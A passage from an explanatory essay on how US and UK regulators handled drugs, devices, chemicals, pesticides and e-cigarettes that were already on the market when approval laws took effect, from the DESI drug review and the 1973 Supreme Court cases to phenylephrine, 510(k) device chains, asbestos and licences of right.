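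Upjohn's more sympathetic argument was that it could not have run proper trials in the months after the FDA's announcement. By its own estimate, they would have taken two years. The court replied that the FDA had asked the company for its best evidence as early as October 1966. A two-year trial begun then would have finished about two months before the announcement.

The company also accused Ley of prejudging the case by discussing it before Congress in May 1969. The court found no bias, because he had been describing an order he had already signed. I find this answer slightly weaker than its others, since Ley still had to rule on Upjohn's objections to that order.

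Many doctors objected for a different reason. They thought a doctor who knows the patient is better placed than an agency to choose the drug. In January 1969 an Upjohn vice president had urged them to protest that the FDA was violating "the physician's right to prescribe", and the trade association's lawyer warned against "an authoritarian official determination of what is good for medicine".

Before the 1962 law, Congress had already heard evidence on the other side. Leading physicians testified that nobody could keep up with the research on 400 new drugs a year, and senators heard that companies spent $5,000 a year per doctor on promotion. The profession was also divided. The American Medical Association's Council on Drugs had condemned fixed antibiotic combinations for at least a dozen years, yet the association's journal kept running ads for them. The journal refused to print a warning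 from the five panel chairmen, which the New England Journal of Medicine published in May 1969.

The doctors' objection is weaker because patients could still get the same treatment another way. The FDA left novobiocin on sale by itself, with a severe warning, for serious infections that safer drugs could not treat. A doctor who wanted to give a patient both antibiotics could prescribe them separately and adjust each dose.

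### The Supreme Court's decisions of June 1973

Other manufacturers kept fighting in court, and the appeals courts began to disagree. On 18 June 1973 the Supreme Court decided four of these cases, and the FDA won on almost every general point.

*Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* concerned Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and period pain. The U.S. Supreme Court approved the FDA's practice of refusing hearings to makers that lacked suitable studies. It reasoned that the agency could never finish its work if it had to hold a hearing, even a pointless one, for every drug the panels had questioned.

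The Court also limited when the FDA could refuse a hearing. The agency could refuse if a study plainly broke a precise rule, for example by leaving out any summary of how the researchers analysed their data. Where a rule called for judgement, such as whether the patients were "suitable", a refusal might be improper. A reviewing court had to check that the FDA had described the study accurately and that the faults the agency found were conclusive. A majority of the justices thought Hynson's evidence on Lutrexin was good enough, so the company earned a hearing.

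Hynson also argued that its drug needed no approval, a claim that could have undone the whole review. The law required approval only for a "new drug", and a drug that experts generally recognised as safe and effective might not count as new. Hynson wanted to prove this recognition with doctors' testimony and published reports, even if the studies had no controls. The Court held that general recognition required at least the same substantial evidence as an approval. Otherwise, a maker that lost its approval for lack of good trials could have kept selling the drug by claiming it had never needed approval.

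In *Weinberger v. Bentex Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the FDA could decide whether a drug was new and therefore needed approval, subject to review by the courts. Bentex and other companies sold copies of drugs containing pentylenetetrazol, a stimulant, without approvals of their own. An appeals court had ruled that only a court could decide whether they needed approval. In *Hynson*, the Supreme Court added that a single FDA order could cover every copy of a drug, as long as each maker had a chance to be heard. If the FDA had needed to sue each company in turn, one maker might have lost its product while its competitors kept selling the same drug for months or years.

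Ciba, the maker of Ritonic Capsules, challenged the FDA's withdrawal order in an appeals court and lost. It also filed a separate suit in New Jersey, arguing that the FDA had no power to decide the drug's status. In *CIBA Corp. v. Weinberger* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FDA could decide a drug's status in its own proceedings and that Ciba could not use the second suit to reopen the matter.

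The last case, *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger*, tested the 1962 exemption for drugs not "covered" by an application in effect. USV sold nine products made with an extract of citrus skins, for ailments from bleeding to ulcerative colitis. Seven had gone through the application process in the 1950s. USV claimed that it had withdrawn those applications in 1961 by writing to the FDA that the products were no longer new drugs and by no longer filing reports on them.

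The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this, holding that Congress had meant to exempt only drugs that had never been subject to new-drug regulation. Companies had filed 43 applications for products of this type, only some of which were active in 1962, and there was no reason to think that an application's status was related to whether the product worked. The Court also denied the exemption to copies, whichever company made them. It acknowledged that the FDA could have pursued exempt copies for misleading labels, but considered that method far too slow because the government would have had to prove each violation in court.

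### What stayed on sale

After these decisions, a maker without a controlled study had little chance of winning. It could still gain time by requesting a hearing.

Panalba's removal had gone relatively quickly because the drug was dangerous. Ley wrote in a May 1969 memo that if effectiveness were the only issue, he would grant a hearing and let sales continue in the meantime. Effectiveness was the only issue for most of the drugs in the review. These drugs wasted patients' money and sometimes kept patients from better treatment, but they did not cause deaths that a congressional committee could investigate.

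The FDA had informal ways to reduce sales. In 1970 it published a list of 369 products it considered ineffective or hazardous, including throat lozenges and a Pepsodent mouthwash. Some makers were already withdrawing their products, while others were fighting in court. The agency sent the list to the armed forces and the Veterans Administration, which treated millions of patients, and Time magazine expected this to at least cut sales.

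More than 40 years later, the FDA was still trying to finish its DESI reviews. In April 2014 it advertised for outside lawyers to help close the remaining cases (Gaffney, 2014, *FDA Looks to Surge Approach to Complete DESI Reviews*). The FDA wrote in the advertisement that the delay let manufacturers "continue to market often ineffective drug products".

In the 2016 answers to Congress that Karst published, the FDA said its open cases covered about 20 active ingredients. It counted just under 250 product codes on sale with those ingredients, of which about 50 belonged to FDA-approved products and roughly 200 did not. There were fewer distinct medicines than codes, because each strength or dosage form can have its own code.

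The FDA has since made slow progress. It lists six final decisions between July 2020 and May 2026. The latest concerned tablets that combined oestrogen with a male hormone, and the original docket number for that case dates from 1976. Five entries remained on its list of open proceedings in July 2026:

| Product | Type of medicine | Year in the docket number |
|---|---|---|
| Donnatal | A barbiturate sedative with drugs that reduce gut spasms | 1975 |
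| Donnatal Extentabs | An extended-release version of Donnatal | 1975 |
| Cetacaine | A mixture of three local anaesthetics | 1975 |
| Oral nitroglycerin, extended release | A heart medicine | 1977 |
| Amphetamines | Stimulants, for use against obesity | 1979 |

The FDA's stated policy is that these drugs may remain on the market while their proceedings are open. The request for a hearing on Donnatal was still unresolved in 2016, and the case was still open ten years later. The proceeding has lasted about 51 years, more than twice as long as the 24 years in which US law required new drugs to be safe but did not require them to be effective. The FDA has neither confirmed that Donnatal works nor made a final decision that it does not.

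## What happened to the drugs that the review never reached?

Donnatal and the other drugs in the efficacy review either had an application on file with the FDA or closely resembled a drug that did. Thousands of other medicines met neither condition. The FDA had not checked most of them for safety or effectiveness, but pharmacies sold them for decades.

### Drugs with no application

The oldest of these medicines were on sale in some form before the 1938 law. Others appeared between 1938 and 1962, when a maker could decide for itself that experts generally recognised its product as safe, or could ask the FDA for an opinion that the product was not a "new drug". The agency issued many such opinions and revoked them all in 1968, according to its enforcement policy guide, *Marketed Unapproved Drugs* (2011). More products arrived after 1962, including versions of older medicines that had also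 never been approved.

The maker of an unapproved drug could argue that the 1938 or the 1962 exemption covered the product, or that experts generally recognised it as safe and effective. Courts read all three grounds very narrowly, and the maker had to prove its case. The FDA takes "drug" to mean the whole product, not just the active ingredient, so a product loses the 1938 exemption if it differs in any respect from the version sold before 1938. The Supreme Court agreed in 1983 that "drug" means the whole product, according to *Termination of the Food and Drug Administration's Unapproved Drugs Initiative* (2021), by the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department.

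Very few companies still sell a medicine with exactly the formula, strength, dosage form and uses it had in 1937. By 2011 the FDA accepted that a prescription drug on the market might in theory qualify for an exemption, but thought it unlikely that any did. Nearly all the drugs the review never reached were therefore illegal.

They stayed on sale because the FDA did little about them. It had no complete list, and products kept entering and leaving the market. Each case took staff time, even if it ended with only a warning letter. In 2011 the agency estimated that there were perhaps several thousand such products, made from several hundred active ingredients. According to Drug Topics, a trade magazine for pharmacists, the FDA estimated that they made up less than 2 percent of prescribed drugs.

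### E-Ferol

In 1983 hospitals began giving premature babies intravenous injections of E-Ferol, a high-potency vitamin E product that its maker sold without FDA approval. Injectable vitamin E for premature babies had been on the market since at least 1949, but E-Ferol contained more of the vitamin and a fairly high concentration of two polysorbates, chemicals that keep an oily substance mixed with water. Later research suggests that the polysorbates probably caused the babies' injuries. The FDA guide lists about 100 babies with adverse reactions, 40 of whom died, while HHS reports 38 deaths and 43 serious injuries.

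The case shows why the FDA insists on looking at the whole product. Vitamin E had been used for decades, and the danger seems to have come from what the maker changed. The same was true of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a known medicine that a company had dissolved in a poisonous solvent. An exemption for old active ingredients would have covered both products.

Representative Ted Weiss held a House hearing on E-Ferol in May 1984 and asked the FDA for a list of every drug sold without an approved application. The agency produced 1,524 pages covering 5,150 products, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA's List of Drugs Marketed Without Approved NDAs*. About 1,800 were under the efficacy review. Another 2,400 were mostly "grandfather" drugs from before 1938, including codeine, phenobarbital and the heart medicine digitalis. The remaining 950 fell outside both groups.

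The total overstates the problem somewhat, because more than 400 of the 950 were biological products that the FDA had licensed under a different law, and the agency believed that many of the others needed no approval. But the list used the "grandfather" label loosely. A computer had compiled it from the FDA's product records, and nobody had compared the formulas and labels of the 2,400 drugs with their pre-1938 versions. If the FDA's later view was right, hardly any of those drugs would have qualified for the exemption.

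In November 1984 a congressional committee told the FDA it was concerned about the thousands of unapproved drugs on the market. In response, the agency extended its enforcement policy, which had covered only products in the efficacy review, to all unapproved prescription drugs. The FDA still had to find the staff to enforce the policy, and it didn't make its next big attempt to clear the market until 2006.

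### The Unapproved Drugs Initiative

The FDA launched that attempt, the Unapproved Drugs Initiative, in June 2006. It wanted makers to apply for approval and planned to remove products whose makers did not. Since it could not pursue thousands of products at once, it published the kinds of case it would put first:

1. drugs with potential safety risks
2. drugs that lacked evidence of effectiveness
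3. fraudulent health products
4. drugs that undermined the approval system, for example by competing with an approved version
5. drugs whose makers were also breaking another rule, such as the one on manufacturing quality
6. drugs that a maker had reformulated to escape enforcement

The FDA had already brought an essential medicine into the approval system. In 1997 it declared that every oral product containing levothyroxine sodium, a treatment for an underactive thyroid, was a new drug that needed approval. Patients had no adequate substitute, so the agency gave makers three years to get approval and let them keep selling in the meantime. It later extended the deadline to four years.

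For most drugs, the initiative instead rewarded the first company to win approval. The FDA would normally wait about a year after that approval, then act against the unapproved versions. In the FDA's example, a second company needs two years to get approved, so the first would compete with unapproved products for one year and have the market to itself for the next. A shorter wait would make the monopoly longer. The FDA hoped this would persuade companies to pay for an application, since otherwise a company that followed the law would bear costs that its competitors avoided.

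Quinine, an old malaria drug, followed this sequence. Between 1969 and 2006 the FDA received 665 reports of adverse events associated with unapproved quinine sulfate, including 93 deaths. Such reports do not prove that the drug was the cause, but the unapproved products' labels did not fully describe its risks. The FDA approved the first quinine sulfate product in August 2005 and announced action against the unapproved ones 16 months later. By February 2021, five approved versions were on the market, four of them generic.

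From 2006 to May 2021 the FDA took 45 actions under the initiative, and makers voluntarily withdrew hundreds of products as a result. HHS counts 13 published notices, 15 warning letters and 17 informal requests, some made by teleconference. About three actions a year is slow, but none of these products had the protection that approval gave Panalba. The FDA did not have to withdraw an approval, because there was none. Each drug was illegal unless its maker could prove an exemption, and the agency could act without warning the maker first.

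These makers were therefore worse off without a licence than they would have been with the deemed licence of 1962, but only because the law banned the sale of new drugs without approval and the exemptions were narrow.

In September 2011 the FDA revised its guide so that any unapproved drug brought to market after 19 September would face immediate action, with no grace period and regardless of its priority. The revised guide carried the same date, so companies had no time to rush out new products. Under the earlier version, makers of lower-priority drugs could in effect expect the FDA to leave them alone for a while, which might have attracted new entrants.

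### The fight over prices

A temporary monopoly encourages companies to seek approval because they can charge more while it lasts, and patients and insurers pay the difference. HHS ended the initiative in November 2020, arguing that the FDA's guide was linked to higher prices and to shortages, and citing a 2017 study by Gupta and colleagues in a pharmacy journal. *In a Surprise Move, the Trump Administration Ends FDA's "Unapproved Drugs Initiative"* (Karst, 2020) points out that the department made the announcement without the FDA.

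Six months later, under a new administration, HHS withdrew the notice as legally and factually inaccurate. It objected that the price claim rested on a single observational study of 26 products, which tracked prices over four years without adjusting for inflation. The objection about inflation is fair, but at 2 percent a year, inflation would add only about 8 percent over four years, which could explain a small increase but not a doubling. The sample was also small, but the programme had taken only 45 actions, so a very large sample was not possible.

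HHS had a stronger case about Daraprim, a drug whose owner raised its price sharply in 2015. The 2020 notice had attributed the increase to the initiative, but Daraprim was never an unapproved drug. The FDA had approved it in 1953 and found it effective in 1971 as part of the efficacy review. Competitors were free to seek approval for a generic version, but none had obtained it. Even so, Daraprim shows that a sole approved seller can raise prices sharply, and the initiative deliberately created sole approved sellers, though only temporarily.

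The two sides also disagreed about shortages. HHS argued in 2021 that approval makes them less likely, because quality problems are a main cause of shortages and approved makers have invested in reliable manufacturing. That is plausible once several companies have approval. But just after the unapproved makers leave, a fault at the one remaining factory could affect every patient.

In the 2020 notice, HHS also asked the public which drugs might be grandfathered or generally recognised as safe and effective, and so need no approval, as the law firm AGG explained in *What's Old is Not New Again*. According to the 2021 notice, HHS also suggested that the FDA had once treated active ingredients from before 1938 as exempt, which the FDA denied. This part of the 2020 notice might have mattered more than the part on prices, because adopting that reading could have made many of the unapproved drugs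 legal without anyone testing them.

The reversal did not fully restore the initiative, since the FDA's guide remained withdrawn. The agency said it would write a new one. Until then, it would go on choosing cases by risk, as it had before 2006. Makers gained no legal rights from the episode, because the guide had only described how the FDA planned to use its powers, and the statute had required approval throughout.

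### Non-prescription drugs

The FDA first included medicines sold without a prescription in the efficacy review, but decided that this was a poor use of its resources. There may have been as many as half a million of these products, according to DePeau-Wilson's *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*, and many contained the same few ingredients. In 1972 the agency instead began reviewing them by class, such as antacids or cold remedies.

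A panel of advisers examined the evidence on each class. The FDA then published the panel's report, a tentative rule and finally a "monograph", which lists the ingredients, doses and label claims that makers may use. A company that follows the monograph can sell its product without applying for approval. The FDA thus avoids half a million separate decisions, but a mistake about an ingredient affects every product that contains it.

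Phenylephrine, a decongestant, has been on sale since 1938. The panel on cold medicines looked at 14 studies, 12 of which tested whether the drug worked when swallowed. Seven of the 12 had positive results, and Sterling-Winthrop, which made phenylephrine products, had carried out six of those seven. The panel concluded in 1976 that the drug was safe and effective. The FDA proposed to accept that conclusion in 1985 and did so in a final rule in 1994.

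Few people depended on phenylephrine until the mid-2000s, when Congress moved pseudoephedrine, a rival decongestant, behind the pharmacy counter because criminals could turn it into methamphetamine. Companies replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine in products such as Sudafed PE. Customers soon complained to pharmacists that the new version did nothing, and some pharmacists called a drug information hotline at the University of Florida. Undark's *A Decongestant Debate That Won't Clear Up* (2026) describes how Randy Hatton, who ran the hotline, obtained the old studies from the FDA and typed the data into spreadsheets. Only four of the 11 studies he first received showed a benefit at the standard 10-milligram dose, and he came to suspect those four were fraudulent.

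Hatton and his colleague Leslie Hendeles petitioned the FDA in 2007 to reconsider the dose. That December the agency's advisers voted 11 to 1 that the 10-milligram dose might be effective. FDA's *Proposed Administrative Order (OTC000036)* (2024) records that the available studies were about 40 years old and had included fewer than 200 people in total. The only new evidence on phenylephrine at the meeting came from two industry studies that exposed people to pollen in a controlled room. In these studies, a single dose of phenylephrine did no better than a placebo, whereas pseudoephedrine relieved congestion.

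The committee asked for larger trials, and companies ran them. One tested several doses in 539 adults with seasonal allergies and found that no dose beat a placebo, even at four times the standard amount. One likely reason is that the gut breaks down most of the drug before it reaches the blood. In 2015 Hatton and Hendeles filed a second petition, asking the FDA to remove oral phenylephrine from the monograph. The agency did not reconvene its advisers until September 2023, when all 16 agreed that the evidence did not show that the drug worked.

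The manufacturers' trade association still defends the drug, and told the FDA that "not every drug is effective for every patient". An average can hide a minority who benefit, but if that minority were large, the trial of 539 people should have shown at least some difference from placebo, and nobody has identified who these patients are. Mary Tinetti, who chaired the 2007 committee, had pointed to the millions of customers "voting with their pocketbook". Upjohn had made a similar argument for Panalba. The argument is no stronger here, since customers may have bought the drug because the alternative had moved behind the counter.

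Phenylephrine's safety probably explains much of the delay. When researchers linked another decongestant, phenylpropanolamine, to strokes in women, the FDA moved quickly to get it off the market. Phenylephrine caused very few serious side effects, and removing it would be costly for the industry because Americans were spending about $1.8 billion a year on products containing it.

In November 2024 the FDA proposed to remove oral phenylephrine from the monograph. Companies may keep selling it until the agency issues a final order, as FDA's *Key Information about Nonprescription, Over-the-Counter (OTC), Oral Phenylephrine* explains. The public comment period closed in May 2025. Nearly two years after the proposal there was still no final order, according to the Money Talks News consumer guide *Stop Buying This Cold Medicine. The FDA Says It Doesn't Work*. Congress had simplified the procedure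 for changing monographs in 2020, so the old rulemaking process cannot fully explain the delay.

Customers have sued to get their money back, filing nearly 100 class actions. They alleged that companies had sold at least $12 billion worth of the drug since 2016 while knowing that it did not work. In July 2026 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected most of their state-law claims in *Yousefzadeh v. Johnson & Johnson Consumer Inc* (2026). It reasoned that customers could not sue makers for labeling the products as nasal decongestants, because the monograph required that label. The court let customers pursue claims about the words "maximum strength", which companies had added themselves, and claims about brand-name products that the FDA had approved individually.

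The monograph therefore keeps phenylephrine on sale and protects its makers from most of the lawsuits that might have driven the drug off the market without FDA action. The Daily Record's *Drugmakers, retailers must face 'maximum strength' claim in decongestant false ad litigation* (2026) reported that Judge Denny Chin acknowledged this might seem unfair but wrote that the remedy had to come from the agency.

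## How did other approval laws treat existing products?

In 1976 Congress passed two laws that had regulators check new medical devices and new industrial chemicals before sale. Both laws left existing products on the market, and neither set a deadline for regulators to finish reviewing them. The device review took 43 years, and the chemical review is still going on. Later laws on pesticides and e-cigarettes put more pressure on makers, and Britain had tried a different approach with its old medicines in 1971.

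### Medical devices

The cutoff date for medical devices was 28 May 1976, the day the Medical Device Amendments became law. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, from tongue depressors in class I to pacemakers and replacement heart valves in class III. A new class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires evidence from the maker, usually including clinical data, that the device is safe and effective.

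A class III device already on sale could stay on sale without approval until the FDA called for applications for that type of device. Makers then had 90 days to file, as the FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016) explains. A maker that filed on time could keep selling during the review but had to stop immediately if the FDA refused approval.

More than 170 types of class III device began in this position, according to the FDA's *515 Program Initiative*, and the agency meant the arrangement to be temporary. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to decide by December 1995 whether to move each remaining type to a lower class or keep it in class III and require approval. *Medical Devices* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, followed 117 types that the FDA had listed in a 1994 plan. By October 2008 the FDA had moved 45 of them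 to a lower class and required approval for 53, which left 19 undecided.

Those totals make the FDA's progress look somewhat better than it was. The FDA had listed 44 of the 117 types as rarely used any more, and 39 of the 53 types for which it later required approval were among them. Of the 73 types in ordinary use, it had moved 41 to a lower class, required approval for 14 and left 18 undecided. Four of the undecided types were on its 1994 list of 15 high-priority devices, which it thought posed an unreasonably high risk to public health.

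FDA officials gave no completion date when the auditors asked for one. GAO later recorded that the agency started a new programme in 2009 for the 26 types it counted as unfinished, missed its own target of mid-2015, and completed the work in December 2019.

### Approval by comparison

The device law also lets a new device share the regulatory status of an older one if its maker shows, under section 510(k), that the two are "substantially equivalent." The older device, called the predicate, must already be legally on the market, and both must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the difference raises no new types of safety or effectiveness questions and the evidence shows that the new device performs as well as the predicate.

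The predicate may itself have reached the market through comparison with an older device. Suppose device A was on sale in 1975 and nobody had tested it properly. In 1985 a company gets device B cleared by comparing it with A, and in 1995 another gets device C cleared by comparing it with B. Each comparison shows, at best, that the newer device is no worse than the one before. If A was dangerous, B and C could be just as dangerous and still pass.

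Small differences can also add up along the chain. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, notes that the FDA never clearly defined some key terms in the test and has therefore cleared significantly altered and even novel devices as equivalent to established predicates.

Chains of comparisons were probably an unintended result of a sensible reform. In 1988 the law still required comparisons with devices from before 1976, and GAO urged Congress to let the FDA use currently marketed devices instead. A recent device is usually a more informative comparison than one that doctors stopped using years ago. But when a company cites a device from four years earlier, it is easy to overlook that nobody ever tested the original.

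The FDA did turn some devices away. From 2003 to 2007, it cleared 67 percent of the class III devices submitted for comparison with existing devices, and 90 percent of those in the lower classes. But even a careful comparison did not show whether a high-risk device was safe and effective.

### Metal-on-metal hips

A metal-on-metal hip is an artificial joint in which a metal ball moves inside a metal socket. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising et al., 2012) reports that more than 500,000 US patients have received one, most between 2003 and 2010. One type failed in nearly half of cases within six years.

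The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the implant's lineage back more than five decades through 95 devices, ending at three hips from before 1976. Their makers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery far more often than with other hips, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). The ASR XL also combined features previously found only in separate devices, so no earlier device provided evidence of how they would work together.

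Two months after the clearance, Australia's joint replacement registry reported that patients with the ASR XL needed repeat surgery unusually often. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales found that about 13 percent of patients had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide the same year.

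Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have caught the problem, since it was visible in the Australian data after nine months. That seems right, although premarket approval would not have guaranteed a good trial. Redberg acknowledged in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that the FDA sometimes approves devices without a randomised trial. Laboratory tests were a poor substitute. Researchers who examined failed metal-on-metal hips found more wear than the tests submitted for clearance had predicted, according to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*.

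The FDA could have acted before most of these operations took place. In August 2001 its advisers recommended keeping metal-on-metal hips in class III because too little was known to control their risks with less strict rules. The agency did not propose requiring applications for approval until January 2013, and it issued the order in February 2016, with a deadline of 18 May. No FDA-approved metal-on-metal total hip is now on sale in the United States.

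The 2016 order would have let makers continue selling if they applied on time, but according to the FDA's website, all of them had to stop. The most likely explanation is that nobody applied. The recalls had probably destroyed most of the demand by then, so there may have been few products left for the deadline to remove.

A manufacturer could still use a recalled device as the predicate for a new one unless the FDA had formally removed the recalled device from the market or a court had found it adulterated or misbranded. Most recalls are voluntary, so a bad design remained available as a predicate even if its maker withdrew it quickly.

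Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, measured how far this could spread. They studied 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. For the 74 with usable records, the immediate predicates were on average only about four and a half years older, but 52 of the meshes could be traced to products from before 1976. The other 22 could not be fully traced because documents were missing. The traced chains began with just six old meshes, one of which, Mersilene, had 183 descendants.

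Twelve of the 74 meshes descended from at least one of three that makers had recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. The twelve do not necessarily share those flaws, because later makers may have changed the parts that failed. But the FDA publishes only each device's immediate predicates, so a surgeon would have to trace a mesh's full ancestry to learn that it descended from a recalled one.

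In the drug review, a finding against one drug also applied to its copies. A device, however, could use its predicate's status to enter the market but did not automatically lose its own clearance when the predicate failed.

Makers of devices cleared without full review had less protection from lawsuits by injured patients. In its 2016 order, the FDA summarised two Supreme Court decisions on such lawsuits. In 1996 the Court let patients sue over the design of a device cleared by comparison, because clearance had imposed no federal requirements on that design. In 2008 it blocked similar claims against the maker of a fully approved device.

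### Industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the EPA began these reviews in 1979, and all could stay on the market. To restrict one, the agency had to collect the data and then prove that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk".

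The EPA rarely managed this. In *Chemical Regulation*, a GAO official's testimony to the Senate, Stephenson (2006) reported that the agency had required testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000. He blamed the law for placing the cost and delay of getting data on the EPA instead of the companies. The agency also generally needed some evidence of risk or heavy exposure before it could order the tests that would measure the risk.

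By 1994 the EPA had reviewed about 2 percent of the existing chemicals, according to GAO. In 2009, GAO counted five existing chemicals that the EPA had restricted under the act since 1976. GAO's 1994 report had counted nine, probably because it included new chemicals.

Asbestos was a major test of the Toxic Substances Control Act because it causes lung cancer and other diseases, and the evidence against it was far stronger than for most chemicals. In 1989 the EPA issued a rule to phase out most uses of asbestos. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the rule because the EPA had not supported it with "substantial evidence".

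The 1962 drug law required the maker to supply substantial evidence, but under this act the EPA needed substantial evidence to justify a ban. The act also required the EPA to choose the least burdensome way of dealing with a risk. The court held that the agency should have considered milder measures, such as warning labels, before turning to a ban.

Asbestos went into many products, some with safety functions, and the court could reasonably ask whether substitutes in a car's brakes, for example, were safer. But the standard required the EPA to analyse every product and every alternative, and the agency had already spent about ten years on the rule. The ban survived for new uses and for products that had already gone out of production, but not for asbestos products that companies were still making.

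Congress rewrote the law in June 2016 with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The act dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and made it easier for the EPA to order tests. It also required the EPA to judge a chemical's risk without considering cost, which the agency may weigh only when choosing a remedy. The EPA had to have evaluations of at least 20 high-priority chemicals under way by the end of 2019, and it normally has three years to complete each one, with a possible six-month extension.

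In March 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, the EPA used the revised law to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still imported into the United States. At the pace set in 2016, 20 chemicals every three years, the EPA would need 9,300 years to evaluate the backlog of 62,000. It will never need to evaluate most of them, since many are low-risk or no longer in use, but the law still leaves unexamined chemicals on the market by default.

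### Pesticides

Pesticides had needed federal registration for decades, so the old ones already had licences. But makers had obtained many of them with tests that scientists had since come to consider obsolete. By the 1980s the EPA was supposed to be re-examining about 35,000 products, but in 1989 GAO described the agency's review as still at a preliminary stage.

One obstacle was compensation. When the EPA suspended and cancelled a pesticide, it had to reimburse holders for their losses, up to the cost of the product. It also had to accept some of the leftover stock and dispose of it at public expense, according to the EPA's history of the law. This gave a regulator with a limited budget a reason to hesitate before cancelling a widely used product.

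Attempts to amend the law failed in 1982 and 1986. *1988 FIFRA Amendments* (Ferguson and Gray, 1989) explains that Congress succeeded in 1988 after dropping the most disputed issues, including groundwater contamination and farmers' liability. The amendments set deadlines for makers to supply complete test data and then for the EPA to review it and decide. They also charged makers fees that helped pay for the work, and largely ended the duty to compensate them.

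The EPA's pesticide reregistration programme covered every pesticide first registered before 1 November 1984. The agency sorted about 1,150 active ingredients into 613 related groups, which it called cases. It issued decisions on 384 cases, or 63 percent, according to *Pesticide Reregistration Facts*. The other 229 ended in cancellation.

The maker had to commission the missing studies and pay the fees, and for a pesticide with small sales it could be cheaper to give up the registration, so a cancelled case does not mean that the EPA found the ingredient dangerous. The EPA could also restrict products that it allowed to stay on the market, by removing particular uses, requiring buffer zones around treated fields or making workers wear protective clothing.

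Some deadlines slipped. A 2003 law required the EPA to finish its decisions on pesticides used on food by August 2006 and on all others by 3 October 2008. The agency completed the last of them in September 2008, 20 years after Congress started the programme.

Even then, the EPA had assessed only the ingredients. Each of the 24,974 products containing them still needed its own reregistration. The agency had made decisions on 20,781 by the autumn of 2018 (EPA 2020). Four years later, 3,826 were still waiting, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Issues Annual Progress Report on Pesticide Reregistration Performance Measures and Goals*. The agency completed 86 actions in fiscal 2022, 83 of them cancellations, and at that rate would need about 44 more years to finish.

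Under a general policy from 1991, dealers and users could usually sell or use up stock of a cancelled product that had already left the maker, according to a later EPA cancellation notice. The exceptions were products that posed a risk concern or had failed to meet the reregistration requirements.

The EPA now reviews every pesticide periodically, whatever its age. The first round covered 726 cases, with a deadline of 1 October 2022. Of the 461 cases involving conventional pesticides, the EPA reported final or interim decisions in more than 80 percent, and it had cancelled some or all uses in a quarter of those decided. Periodic review removes much of the advantage of being an old product, because old and new products alike will have to meet later standards.

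### Medicines in the United Kingdom

Britain's Medicines Act 1968 created a licensing system that took effect in 1971. Medicines already on the market received a "product licence of right", a deemed licence that the government issued without assessing the medicines. Members of Parliament usually put the number of these licences at 36,000, while ministers later said about 39,000.

The government announced its plan for reviewing these licences in 1974 and aimed to finish by the end of 1983. An expert body, the Committee on the Review of Medicines, began reviewing medicines by type of treatment in 1975. In July 1978 a health minister told Parliament that the review would probably not finish on time, according to Hansard (1978), the official record of parliamentary proceedings.

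In 1979 the government added a quicker, less detailed check of medicines of every type so that the committee could review the potentially hazardous ones first. Hansard (1980) records that officials had checked about 4,500 by January 1980. An estimated 19,500 licences still needed full or partial review. The whole exercise cost between £500,000 and £600,000 a year in the late 1970s.

By December 1983, when the review should have been over, about 16,000 licences of right remained, according to Hansard (1983), so nearly 60 percent of the original licences had gone. The minister, Kenneth Clarke, could not say how many had disappeared because of the review. Some makers presumably gave up their licences to avoid defending them, but others would have dropped unprofitable medicines over 12 years anyway.

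The committee itself rejected very few medicines. Of about 3,360 it had reviewed by March 1989, it allowed some 3,205 to stay and removed about 160, or 5 percent, according to Hansard (1989). Those figures exclude medicines that companies had withdrawn themselves. Hansard also records an answer from late 1985 stating that, over the previous six years, 5,185 licences of right had been cancelled and the authorities had revoked only 47.

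Companies with weak evidence had every reason to withdraw before the committee reached their products. The medicines that stayed for a decision were therefore probably better than average, and their results don't show that nearly all the old medicines were good. The FDA's drug review had a much higher failure rate, but it counted products judged ineffective even if their makers then dropped them.

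The British licensing office was meanwhile struggling with new applications, and *Study of Control of Medicines* (1987), an official review, described it as "showing signs of overload". European law set a deadline of May 1990 for bringing older medicines up to the common standard, about 19 years after the licences of right began.

### E-cigarettes

E-cigarettes were barely on the US market when Congress passed the 2009 tobacco law. The FDA extended the law to them with a rule that took effect on 8 August 2016. Every e-cigarette then needed authorisation unless it had been on sale on 15 February 2007, the law's original cutoff date. By August 2020 the agency had not recognised any e-cigarette as meeting that condition, according to FDA's *Perspective*. The early cutoff also left companies without a suitable predicate, the older product they needed for comparison to use the shorter route to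 authorisation.

The FDA could have ordered all these products off the market immediately, but it gave makers time to apply and in 2017 postponed the deadline for e-cigarettes to 2022. Public health groups sued over the delay. In the summer of 2019, Judge Paul Grimm of the federal court in Maryland set a deadline of 12 May 2020 (Kress, *Tobacco Cos. Line Up to File PMTAs as New Deadline Nears*). The court later moved it to 9 September 2020 because of the pandemic. If a maker applied on time, its product could stay on sale for up to a year during the FDA's review, according to *Perspective* (Zeller, 2021).

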